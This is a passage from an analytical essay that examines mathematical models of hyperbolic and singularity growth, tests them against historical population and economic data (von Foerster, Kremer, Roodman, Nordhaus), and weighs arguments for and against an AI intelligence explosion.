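T = X0^(1−φ) / (g(φ−1)).

The left-hand side is then X raised to a negative power, which can fall to zero only if X becomes infinite, so T is the date of a finite-time singularity.

Suppose X starts at 1 and grows at first by 2 percent a year, so that g = 0.02.

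| φ | X after 100 years | X after 500 years | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 36 | Never |
| 0.9 | 6.2 | About 1,000 | Never |
| 1 | 7.4 | About 22,000 | Never |
| 1.1 | 9.3 | Infinite | After 500 years |
| 1.5 | Infinite | No value | After 100 years |

With φ = 1.1, infinitely many doublings fit into 500 years because each takes about 7% less time than the one before. The first takes 33.5 years, the second 31.2 and the third 29.1, and the whole infinite series adds up to 500 years. With φ = 1, every doubling takes 34.7 years, so the total grows without limit.

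Since gX0^(φ−1) is the percentage growth rate at the start, T equals 1 divided by the product of (φ−1) and that rate. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) points out that growth doesn't have to follow the equation exactly. If φ is above 1 and growth is always at least gX^φ, X becomes infinite no later than T.

### Two quantities that feed each other

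A modeller doesn't have to assume an exponent above 1 directly. It can emerge when two quantities feed each other, as in the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 model of population and technology. Kremer starts with output Y, which depends on technology A and population L:

Y = Y0(AL)^(1−α), with α between 0 and 1.

Because the exponent is below 1, doubling the population less than doubles output. Kremer then assumes that population always grows until output per person falls to subsistence level. He also assumes that A' = BLA, where B is a constant, because more people means more inventors, and inventors build on existing technology.

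If output per person stays constant, L^α must stay proportional to A^(1−α). The percentage growth rate of population is therefore (1−α)/α times that of technology, which is BL. Combining the two gives

L' = [B(1−α)/α]L².

This is the central equation with φ = 2. The model produces a singularity only when its two halves are combined, since a fixed population would give exponential growth in technology and fixed technology would give a constant population. When φ is 2, the time to the singularity, T, is 1 divided by the current growth rate, so a population growing at 1 percent a year would become infinite in a century. The result depends on people turning every gain in output into more children, and it fails if richer families have fewer. Kremer also tested his model against population history.

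Sandberg describes an extension that adds capital and can reach a singularity even with a constant population. The growth of technology is proportional to K^β × A^θ, where K is capital and A is existing technology. A singularity is possible if β + θ is above 1. For example, if both exponents are 0.6, capital and technology have increasing returns together, though neither does alone.

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, applied the same idea to computer science. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, starts from the moment when machines of roughly human ability can join the people doing the research. He sets the size of the human research community to 1 and writes c for its size once machines are included. The amount of computing power that a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1. His two equations are

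c' = Rx and (log x)' = Ac.

The first says that spending at rate R adds machines to the community, and adds more of them as computing gets cheaper. The second says that computing power per dollar improves at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. Without machines, Solomonoff assumed, this power would double every four years, so A is log(2)/4, or about 0.173. Combining the equations gives

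c' = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

Once c is large, the c² term dominates and growth again has φ = 2. R = 1 means spending enough each year to buy, at the starting price, machines equal to the whole human community. Solomonoff reported that c would become infinite after 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01, and Sandberg's survey repeats these figures. Redoing the integral gives about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years. The discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion that cutting spending to a hundredth makes the time to the singularity less than five times as long.

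Solomonoff thought the middle case was realistic. He guessed that ten thousand machines, each with the computing power of a human brain, would cost $100 billion in 1985 and $100 million forty years later. Spending $10 million a year at that point would make R equal to 0.1. In this case, the community takes nearly ten years to grow tenfold, but only about one more year to reach a hundred times its original size, six weeks before the singularity.

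The equations assume that a community a hundred times as large improves computing a hundred times as fast, with no duplicated work and no waiting for new factories. In an afterthought, Solomonoff suggested that the effect might be stronger still, because the parts of one large machine could share ideas far better than separate scientists can. He had no measurements to support either idea.

### Fast growth that stays finite

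Kurzweil's model grows faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity. He begins by letting knowledge W and the speed of technology drive each other in direct proportion, which gives exponential growth. He then adds computing resources N that grow exponentially by themselves:

W' = kNW, with N = e^(ht).

The solution is a double exponential, an exponential inside another exponential:

W = W0 exp[(k/h)(e^(ht) − 1)].

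If k and h are both 0.02, knowledge grows about 600-fold in a century, compared with 7.4-fold under ordinary exponential growth. But W is still finite at every date.

Sandberg questions the assumption that computing resources grow on a fixed schedule. Knowledge presumably helps the economy that pays for computers, so N should depend on W. If N were proportional to W^0.1, for example, Kurzweil's equation would become the central one with φ = 1.1 and would have a singularity. Sandberg says that any positive feedback from knowledge to computing would have essentially this effect, but that is too strong. If N grows only as the logarithm of W, which is slower than any positive power of W, the solution is still a double exponential, with no singularity.

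*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) explains a general test for whether growth produces a singularity. When growth follows X' = f(X), the time needed to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(X) from X0 upwards. If the integral is finite, there is a singularity. The integral is finite for X(log X)² but infinite for X log X, so growth can be faster than exponential without having a singularity. Modellers who consider only powers of X miss this possibility.

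In his discussion with Vinge and Moravec, Kurzweil defended using a logarithm by arguing that a network's value to each user grows with the logarithm of the number of users. The total value for n users is then proportional to n log n. This is a plausible guess about what people get from the internet, but weak evidence about how quickly knowledge produces more knowledge.

The economist Robin Hanson's model of machine labour doesn't require increasing returns. In a simplified version, output is K^α × L^(1−α), where K is capital and L is labour, and people invest a fixed share of output in new capital. With a fixed workforce, capital grows in proportion to K^α, so φ equals α, which is below 1. If machines can do the workers' jobs, factories can produce labour as well as equipment. L then grows along with K, and φ rises to 1. Growth becomes exponential, at a rate that depends on how fast factories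 can make machines.

In Hanson's full model, computers at first make human labour more valuable. As computers get cheaper, they begin to replace people, and wages fall along with computer prices. The economy then grows at least ten times as fast as today and doubles in months. An economy that doubled every six months would be about a million times larger after ten years. That would be a technological singularity by most definitions, even though φ never exceeded 1. Growth is this fast partly because Hanson assumes that computer technology improves faster than other technology. He leaves out the effect of faster economic growth on technological progress, which would speed up the change further. He expects the number of machine minds to run into resource limits, so that consumption per mind falls.

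Logistic growth adds a ceiling K, which here stands for the highest value X can reach:

X' = r(K − X)X.

While X is small, K − X is almost equal to K and growth looks exponential. If the ceiling is 1,000 and growth starts at 2 percent a year, the rate is still 1.8 percent when X reaches 100. It falls to 1 percent at 500 and approaches zero near 1,000. Sandberg says this pattern would suit a universe with a finite number of useful facts, in which each discovery makes the next harder to find. Multiplying gX^φ by (1 − X/K) adds a ceiling to hyperbolic growth, which then accelerates for a time before it levels off.

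### What follows from small increasing returns

Raising φ from 1 to 1.1 turns steady, unending growth into a singularity. This is the basis for Sandberg's main conclusion, that even small increasing returns can produce radical growth. The conclusion is mathematically correct and is a good reason to look for increasing returns in the real economy.

It is much weaker evidence that a singularity will happen. Any growth model with φ above 1 produces a singularity, so the number of models that do so is not evidence about the world until somebody has measured φ. Kremer's and Solomonoff's models do not confirm each other, since both assume feedback strong enough to produce one. Sandberg calls it unsurprising that so many models show rapid or singular growth, and says the real question is whether models that correspond closely to reality can do so.

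Jafari and colleagues propose measuring φ by plotting the logarithm of the growth X' against the logarithm of X, where φ is the slope of the line. This is difficult in practice because very different futures can have similar beginnings. In the table above, a century of growth multiplies X by 6.2, 7.4 or 9.3 when φ is 0.9, 1 or 1.1. The average growth rates are about 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2 percent a year, and modest errors in the records could hide the difference.

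Even perfect records would not show whether a singularity will occur, because φ may change as X grows. Ord stresses that a singularity depends on how f(X) behaves as X grows without limit, so no measurement over a limited range can confirm it or rule it out without an assumption about the rest of the curve. A measured φ of 1.1 would make a long period of acceleration more likely, but this inference also assumes that the future will resemble the range already observed.

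Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends entirely on how it is measured. The same progress is linear on a logarithmic scale. In the equation, φ = 1 on the original scale becomes φ = 0 on the logarithmic one. Jafari and colleagues claim that their measured exponent would stay the same under any rescaling of test results that keeps them in the same order. Walsh's example shows that this is wrong, since taking logarithms keeps the order but changes the exponent.

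The choice of scale affects φ more than it affects whether there is a singularity. If X becomes infinite on some date, its logarithm becomes infinite on the same date. But one measure can become infinite while another stays finite. Ord gives the example of a system that makes fewer and fewer mistakes. The average time between its failures could go to infinity while the share of tasks it completes correctly only reached 100 percent. The system would then be perfectly reliable at those tasks, but might still be unable to do others.

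### When the answer is infinity

No population or stock of knowledge can become infinite, so some economists reject growth models that imply one could. Hakenes and Irmen set two requirements that only φ = 1 meets. Knowledge must never become infinite within a finite time, which rules out φ above 1, and it must never have been zero at a finite date in the past, which rules out φ below 1. With φ = 0.9 in the example above, knowledge would have been zero 500 years before the start.

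Sandberg replies that a simplified model doesn't have to hold for all time. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also produce infinities, which physicists take as signs of where the theories stop applying. Solomonoff had said the same about his own equations. He thought the assumption most in doubt was that computing would keep getting cheaper, because this had required a series of radically new technologies. He still considered a hundredfold expansion of the research community very likely.

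This reply is sound, and the rule Hakenes and Irmen propose would be hard to apply consistently, because exponential growth also becomes absurd if it continues long enough. At 2 percent a year, a quantity that starts at 1 would pass 10^86, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, in 10,000 years. Economists still use exponential models for shorter periods, and hyperbolic models can be useful in the same way.

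Accounting for the time it takes to design and build each new generation of machines can remove the infinity. The central equation leaves out this delay because it assumes that every gain in X immediately speeds up further gains. For example, if X' = X² and X starts at 1, immediate feedback makes X infinite after one year. If each round of improvement instead takes a year and adds X² at the end, X goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. That is far faster than exponential growth, but X is finite after every round.

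Ord shows that in models with separate rounds of improvement, a singularity requires the rounds to shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time, and the improvements to add up to an unlimited total. If the first round takes two years and each later round takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into four years. But if the improvements shrink in the same way, their total is limited. In an example from Walsh, each generation of a system improves by half as much as the last, and the system never gets beyond twice its original intelligence. Ord considers it very unlikely that rounds of AI development could become arbitrarily short, so he expects any explosive phase to stay finite.

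Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, reach a similar result. In their equations, any fixed delay before improvements take effect prevents a singularity, as does a growth rate that levels off. They call the singularity "a property of the idealised power law", meaning the central equation. They also studied a version without delay in which improvements of random size arrive at random times. The singularity still occurs if and only if φ is above 1, but its date becomes uncertain. Even for an observer who knew every parameter, this uncertainty would shrink only in proportion to the time left.

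If the infinity is the point where a model fails, how far X gets before then is still unknown. With φ = 1.1 and growth starting at 2 percent, X reaches 10 after 103 years and a million after 374, compared with 115 and 691 years under ordinary exponential growth. If some limit stops X at 10, increasing returns will have saved only twelve years, and hardly anyone would call the result a singularity. With a limit of a million, they will have saved more than three centuries. The equation places the singularity after 500 years in both cases, so that date can't be used to predict how far X will grow.

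## Testing the growth models against historical data

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois fitted a hyperbola to the history of world population and worked out that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Few singularity equations have produced a forecast this easy to check. The three collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, left out any that seemed to copy another, and arrived at

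N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the year. It is a solution of the central equation X' = gX^φ with φ almost exactly 2. Population doubles each time half of the remaining years have passed. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7 percent, and the date had a standard error of five and a half years, so nobody should take the exact Friday seriously.

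Crowding slows the growth of most species. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people were different because they communicate, so a larger population can form a more capable coalition against nature. They were confident that technology would keep up with population growth for at least three more generations. They also claimed that the forecast would have become more accurate over the centuries. By their account, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, each using the figures available at the time.

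| Year | Formula (billions) | United Nations estimate (billions) | Yearly growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14% |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 | 114% |

Sandberg dates the formula's failure to 1970, but world population didn't fall below the predicted totals until the mid-1990s. Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, about halfway to doomsday, the world had more people than the formula predicted. The growth rate had peaked at a little over 2 percent a year in the 1960s and then fell to about 1 percent, while the formula required it to keep rising. The total took longer to fall behind because it was above the curve when the slowdown began.

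Population growth slowed because people had fewer children even as output rose. Women had about five children each in the early 1950s and about two and a half by the late 2010s.

Moving doomsday later does not make the formula fit the data. With the other two constants unchanged, matching the 2020 population requires a doomsday in 2043, and matching the 2026 population requires one in 2048, a shift of about five years over six years.

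Defenders of the hyperbola changed the equation instead. The physicist Sergey Kapitza kept the idea that growth depends on the square of the population but added a limit on how fast people can reproduce. His equation never reaches infinity, and its largest annual increase in population comes in 2000. United Nations estimates put that peak around 1990, so his version describes the slowdown reasonably well. But Kapitza was writing in the 1990s and 2000s, when the slowdown was already decades old, so he could choose an equation to fit it.

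In Andrey Korotayev's model, much as in Kremer's, population and technology increase each other's growth, and the result is still hyperbolic. Francis Heylighen reconciles the model with the slowdown in population growth by supposing that families switched from raising many children to investing more in a few, so that growth continued in technology instead of population. He may be right, but then population data can no longer be used to test the model, and the evidence has to come from economic output.

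### Population since one million BC

In 1993, Michael Kremer tested his model of population and technology on the period before the post-1970 slowdown, when growth was speeding up. The model has φ = 2, so the percentage growth rate of population should be proportional to population. Kremer assembled population figures going back to one million BC, calculated the average growth rate between each pair of dates, and used these rates to estimate φ. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reports that one version of the calculation gave 2.03. Another, with data ending in 1960, gave 2.22 with a standard error of 0.11. Both are fairly close to the prediction, although stopping in 1960 leaves out the years in which the relationship broke down.

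Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another after the last ice age. By about 1500 the Old World, the largest region, had the densest population, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. Everyone on tiny Flinders Island had died out. An advantage of this comparison is that it doesn't rely on population figures from the distant past, but five regions are a small sample, and they also differed in crops, animals and climate.

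The ancient population figures in the main test are very poor. Kremer's oldest ones come from a 1960 article by the ecologist Edward Deevey, who put the human population at 125,000 in one million BC and at one million in 300,000 BC. Deevey's figure for 300,000 BC is an assumed density of 0.012 people per square kilometre multiplied by an area of 85 million square kilometres. Kenneth Weiss later did the same kind of calculation for an early period and published a figure of half a million people, but Roodman redid the multiplication and found that Weiss's inputs give 9.65 million.

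Kremer and Roodman both rely on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for population estimates from 10,000 BC to 1900. Many of these estimates are little more than guesses, and the compilers joked that they had only occasionally plucked a number "out of the sky". They also often inferred a population from what they believed about the local economy, so a test of whether population and technology rise together may partly reflect the assumption behind the estimates.

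The same problem affects a popular way of presenting the record, which is to plot how long the world economy took to double. The Slate Star Codex blog post *1960* does this and finds a nearly straight line pointing at the early 21st century. Modern scholars reconstructed these figures, partly by assuming how population and output are related, so the figures were not available to the ancient Egyptian economist who, the post suggests, could have drawn the line and made the forecast.

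### Steady acceleration or a few jumps

Robin Hanson (2000) fitted several simple curves to estimates of world output over two million years, after replacing the oldest population figures with newer ones. A series of three exponential growth modes fitted the data better than a hyperbola. The modes correspond roughly to hunting, farming and industry, with output doubling every 224,000 years, every 909 years and every 6.3 years. The growth rate is constant within each mode and rises by a factor of 100 to 250 from one mode to the next.

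The estimated industrial doubling time of 6.3 years would require growth of almost 12 percent a year, but world output took about 19 years to double after 2000. Either the industrial mode has not yet reached full speed or the estimate is wrong.

Hanson used the pattern to forecast another growth mode. If the next jump in the growth rate is as large as the last two, output will double every nine to sixteen days. If each mode lasts for about the same number of doublings, the jump should come sometime this century. However, two jumps are too few to show whether there is a rule, and the forecast doesn't identify what would cause the next jump.

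Smooth acceleration and occasional jumps lead to different expectations about the near future. If growth accelerates because the economy gets larger, it should still be accelerating. If growth jumped because of farming and then because of industry, a long period of steady growth is normal and has little bearing on when the next jump will come. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* questions the smooth reading and set off a long dispute. Roodman replied that Garfinkel had concentrated on whether φ equals 2, as Kremer's model requires, although any φ above 1 produces a singularity. That is correct, but it does not settle whether one smooth equation describes history better than a few jumps do. Holden Karnofsky, who drew on the smooth reading to argue that this could be the most important century, calls it a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit in *A note on historical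 economic growth*.

It is hard to tell from historical data whether economic growth accelerated smoothly along a hyperbola or in separate jumps. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rates have risen roughly in proportion to the size of the world economy, as they would under a smooth hyperbola. But any history in which growth was slow when the economy was small and fast when it was large would show a similar pattern, including one with two jumps. Distinguishing between them requires accurate growth rates for the thousands of years between the start of farming and the start of industry, and the figures for that period are guesses.

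### Roodman's random histories

Roodman, who was then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the most careful attempt to fit a singularity equation to economic history. He used gross world product, the total output of the world economy, from 10,000 BC to 2019. In simplified form his equation is

growth rate = sY^(φ−1) + δ + a random shock,

where Y is gross world product, s is the strength of the feedback and δ is a steady loss or gain that does not depend on size. The shocks arrive continuously, and each one changes everything that follows. In some simulated histories an epidemic might delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years.

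Kremer's method treated the error in each observation as if it had no later effects. Roodman tested Kremer's method and his own on simulated histories for which he knew the right answer, and the estimates from Kremer's method were almost three times as widely scattered as those from his own.

Roodman's preferred estimate of φ is 1.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Output becomes infinite by 2047 in half of the simulated futures, and the probability that growth never explodes is about 10^−69. That probability assumes the equation is right, and the chance that the equation is wrong is far larger.

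When Roodman started the series in one million BC instead, the median date moved to 2041. When he also used annual figures after 1950 rather than one per decade, it moved to 2060, and the equation implied a 98 percent chance that early humans would never take off. It is more likely that no single set of constants covers both the time before language and the time after it than that people were very lucky. The problem with the constants is one of Roodman's reasons for preferring the shorter series.

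Roodman checked whether errors in the ancient data could be producing the result. Dividing the oldest figures by 2.7, with smaller corrections for later ones, moved the median date to 2050, and multiplying them by the same factors moved it to 2043. The result is not sensitive to early figures that are all too high or all too low, but it could still be sensitive to errors in how the figures change over time. Roodman had almost no data on ancient incomes, so he assumed subsistence in 10,000 BC and filled gaps by letting income per person rise and fall with population. In his series, world income per person falls slightly between 1300 and 1400, from $551 to $541, because the Black Death killed so many people, whereas historians think the survivors in Europe became richer.

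A commenter on *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman's plain-language account of the work, objected that he had assumed the explosion by choosing an equation in which growth rises with size. The objection is only partly fair, because the equation also allows ordinary exponential growth, which Roodman decisively rejected based on the data. But he rejected only a single exponential, not Hanson's sequence of jumps.

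Roodman's own out-of-sample test provides the more damaging evidence. For each date, he fitted the equation only to earlier observations and then checked where the next one fell in the predicted range. World output was high in that range during the first century of the Industrial Revolution and has been low in it since 1960.

The forecast date also depends on the data used. The median date for the explosion is 2031 with data up to 2000 and 2047 with data up to 2019. With an older series of output estimates by the economist Brad De Long, also ending in 2000, the median is 2022. In 2001 the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted population, output and stock indices with a hyperbola that oscillates faster and faster as it approaches the singularity. They dated the singularity to 2052, give or take ten years. The oscillation lets their curve follow past data more closely, so the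 close fit is weaker evidence than it appears.

Observations have fallen short of the models' predictions for six decades, as population did after 1970. Random shocks can delay an explosion, so a single late date would prove little, but the simplest explanation for such a persistent shortfall is that the feedback has weakened.

Roodman does not expect infinite output. He suspects that the world economy is less stable than economists usually assume, and that it could collapse as well as take off. In one simulation, he let production use up natural resources. Growth accelerated much as it does in the version where output explodes, until it exhausted the resources and output fell to zero.

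He also asks why growth has been so steady recently. American output per person has grown by about 1.7 percent a year since 1820, while US population growth fell from 2.9 to 0.7 percent. Growth models produce a constant rate only if the modeler builds it in, so he is reluctant to treat two centuries of steady growth as a law. His caution is reasonable, but the data for those centuries are much better than the data for the ten thousand years before them.

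### Lists of turning points

Other writers have measured the gaps between major events instead of population or output. In 2002 Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, gathered turning points in cosmic, biological and human history from various sources. He assumed that each event raised the complexity of the world by an amount inversely proportional to the time until the next one. A logistic curve fitted best and put the present about halfway up, so the pace of change should be near its peak and about to slow. Ray Kurzweil replotted the same events and concluded that the rate of major shifts was doubling every decade. Modis replied in 2006, criticizing Kurzweil's method and disputing that the data were independent.

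Both could draw a plausible curve because logistic and accelerating growth diverge only after the midpoint, which Modis had placed in the present. The events on the list therefore could not show which kind of growth was occurring. Modis's measure of complexity could not show this either, because he had calculated it from the same gaps he was trying to explain.

Agreement between lists of great events supports them only to the extent that the lists are independent. Averaging sixteen independent estimates cuts the random error to a quarter, but averaging doesn't reduce it at all if fifteen of the estimates were copied from the sixteenth. People who compile these lists read the same textbooks and one another, so their lists are probably only partly independent. Roodman notes that population estimates have the same weakness, because scholars have repeatedly copied and adjusted earlier figures.

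Recency bias is a more serious problem, because it can produce an apparent singularity even when events happen at a constant rate. Suppose that one important event has happened every year, and that the chance of an event getting onto a list is 2 divided by its age in years. The list will hold about 4.6 events from between 100 and 1,000 years ago, and about the same number from between 1,000 and 10,000 years ago, a period ten times as long. The gaps between listed events shrink in proportion to the time remaining before the present, as they would before a singularity, and the apparent singularity falls in the year someone compiled the list.

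Gerald Hawkins, an astronomer, provided an extreme case of fitting a curve to hand-picked events. He proposed an equation for "mindsteps", or fundamental changes in human thinking, in which every gap is a quarter of the one before:

M = −30,629 + 98,048 (1/4 + 1/4² + ... + 1/4^n).

Hawkins's mindstep equation gives dates of about 6117 BC, AD 11, 1543 and 1926, followed by 2021, 2045 and 2051, and the series ends in 2053. He based the equation on five data points, and it has three adjustable numbers (the starting date, the scale and the ratio between gaps), so very little could have contradicted it. Hawkins also gave no rule for recognising a mindstep, so supporters and critics could disagree about whether the chatbots of the early 2020s were the one due in 2021.

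Researchers who choose different events reach different conclusions about the future. Laurent Nottale and colleagues analysed economic crises and dated the singularity to about 2080. D. J. LePoire sorted discoveries in physics into stages and put the subject's midpoint in 1925, which means that its acceleration ended a century ago. Robert Aunger looked at how societies control energy and found that the intervals between transitions had stopped shrinking. These results would be more credible if the researchers had agreed beforehand on which events to count.

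### Nordhaus's tests

A better test would use quantities that statistical offices already measure and specify in advance which way they should move. The economist William Nordhaus tried this in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017). He defines a singularity as the point at which economic growth passes 20 percent a year, and asks whether the United States shows the changes that should come before it.

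His tests depend on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people switch to something when it becomes cheaper. A good that becomes cheaper takes a larger share of spending if the elasticity is above 1 and a smaller share if it is below 1. Computing has become vastly cheaper, but people still need food, and factories still need materials and energy. If the elasticity is below 1, the things that do not improve eventually take up most of the budget, and further progress in computing hardly affects the economy.

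On the demand side, Nordhaus compared changes in price and spending for 89 categories of American consumption since 1929. The categories whose prices fell fastest generally lost a little of their share of spending, which slowed the growth of consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information services and equipment did gain share, but he found no consistent sign that demand for them is elastic. Even clear evidence of elastic demand would not have pointed to a singularity, because elastic demand can raise growth only to the growth rate of the fastest-improving sector.

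The supply side could produce a true singularity, because information equipment helps make more information equipment. Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed workforce, an elasticity of substitution of 1.25 between labour and capital, and capital that becomes 10 percent more effective every year. Growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Capital ends up with nearly all the income, but wages are rising by 200 percent a year by year 80, because labour receives a small share of an enormous total income.

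He then looked for signs of this process in American data.

| What should happen | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Elasticity close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Fastest in the 1950s, about 1 percent a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive |
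| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Its share has risen, though the share of computers has recently fallen | Positive |
| Hidden gains from computing show up in other industries | No broad acceleration outside information technology | Negative |

Nordhaus extended the trends in the two positive tests to see when they would reach the levels in his simulation. Capital's share of income would reach 80 percent in about 2100, give or take twenty years. Information capital would need more than a century to reach its simulated level. When the paper was new, Hanson counted four of the six predictions as contradicted by the data in his blog post *Failed Singularity Model*. Nordhaus's 2017 table lists three failures and one unclear result.

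The productivity result is the most informative, because an economic singularity requires faster productivity growth. The rise in capital's share is less informative, because housing and measurement problems may explain much of it. The date of 2100 depends on extending a trend of about fifteen years for another eighty-five, and Nordhaus himself calls this kind of projection primitive.

Nordhaus's data series end between 2012 and 2015, so they can show that computers and the internet had not set off a singularity by then, but they don't cover later AI systems. He hoped the tests would serve as a running scoreboard, and they are well suited to this because anyone can repeat them as new figures appear. A sustained rise in productivity growth together with a rising capital share would be hard to dismiss as evidence of a singularity, although good ordinary technology could also cause both for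 a while.

### From past growth to an intelligence explosion

Nordhaus's tests should give decades of warning if information capital gradually displaces everything else. They might give very little if the change begins when machines become able to do AI research, because the national accounts could look ordinary until then. This is why Sandberg thinks historical trends probably can't provide evidence for or against an intelligence explosion.

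Historical averages can mislead even about automation. Nordhaus gives the example of an aircraft, where going from two pilots to one doubles the productivity of pilots, while going from one to none makes it infinite. Nearly all the automation in the historical record is of the first kind, in which a machine makes the remaining people more productive, so the record contains very little evidence about what happens when no human workers remain.

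The exponent for world output also reflects more than the returns to research. In an illustrative economy that Roodman simulated, technology alone has an exponent of 0.5, so research faces strongly diminishing returns and could not produce explosive growth on its own. Growth still becomes explosive because output also funds more people, equipment and education, which all help to produce more technology. AI research could therefore have weak returns despite the estimate of 1.55 for world output, or strong returns despite the slow growth since 1960. Finding out which requires measuring those returns directly.

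The long record is relevant to another route to rapid growth, in which large numbers of machines join the workforce, as in Hanson's model of machine labour. If those machines could do research, they might restore the feedback between population and ideas that weakened when families became smaller, and growth might speed up again without any single system improving itself. The best evidence that growth accelerated in the past is still a set of population figures that their compilers joked about, and confidence in this route depends partly on whether that acceleration was real.

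## Whether AI that improves AI leads to runaway growth

There is no long historical record of machines doing AI research, so the case for an intelligence explosion depends on predicting what will happen once they do. AI improving AI doesn't by itself guarantee an explosion, though Good was sure one would follow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that better AI may not help with the tasks that hold up research, and that more research may not produce better AI. Even if each does lead to the other, each round of improvement could add less than the one before.

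In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad divides the claim into three parts: the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow, its growth will accelerate, and the acceleration will last until it causes a fundamental break in human history. Advocates usually have in mind machines hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as people. The philosopher David Chalmers imagines one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

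Growth would have to be extremely fast to produce a singularity soon. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 percent a year, and 20 years even if output doubles every two years. Most advocates therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. A few years of AI speeding up AI research would fall well short of what they predict, but could still be dangerous.

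### Why growth might not last

Rapid growth usually slows down, as the growth of world population did. Thorstad therefore gives the hypothesis of runaway AI growth a low starting probability and asks for correspondingly strong evidence. The principle is sound, but how low the starting probability should be depends on whether AI research is like the processes that slowed down. Thorstad gives four reasons to think it is.

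One reason to doubt runaway growth is that ideas get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty new drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, and found that a doubling took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad adds that machine researchers would face the same problem, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who looks for them.

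These figures show that research gets harder, but a feedback loop can continue if the researchers improve faster than the problems get harder. At one doubling every two years, chips doubled 21 or 22 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose 18-fold over that period, so each doubling took only about 14 percent more effort than the last. If chips had been doing the research, and twice as many transistors had meant twice as much research, the available effort would have risen by 100 percent with each doubling. Bloom's figure is therefore weak evidence against runaway growth, unless the amount of research grows much more slowly than the number of transistors.

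Thorstad thinks they do add much less. Neil Thompson and colleagues looked at chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved at best linearly. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

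This objection is important, but like Walsh's example of the logarithm, it depends on the scale of measurement. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten times as much as the opponent. A program whose rating rises linearly therefore improves its odds exponentially. Intelligence has no natural unit that would settle which description is right. A feedback loop depends on how much AI research a system can do, which chess ratings don't measure.

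Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the remaining tenth can't, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Improving hardware, for example, requires mines, factories and power plants, and he doubts that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. This is a strong objection to sustained hyperbolic growth but a weaker one to a short burst, because research that ran ten times faster would fit a decade of progress into a year.

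Finally, physical limits will stop any growth process. Packing more transistors into the same area makes chips overheat, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. But these limits don't show how far growth will get before it ends. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues that the limit probably isn't just above human level, because humans are presumably the first species on Earth intelligent enough for science, and there is no reason the first such species should be close to the highest intelligence possible.

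### Chalmers and Bostrom on sustained growth

In 2010 Chalmers based his argument on a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people can build a machine 10 percent more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build another that is 10 percent more intelligent than itself. After 25 such generations, the latest machine is more than ten times as intelligent as the people who built the first one.

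The word "always" is essential because if the gains shrink with each generation, as in Walsh's example, intelligence may never pass a fixed ceiling.

Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He says the difference between their design abilities was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that one case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, cannot show that returns stay high over many generations. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but far worse at designing computers, and that Turing's machines could not design anything. These answers are convincing. The thesis might still hold long enough to produce superintelligence, but the Turing example gives very little evidence that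 it will.

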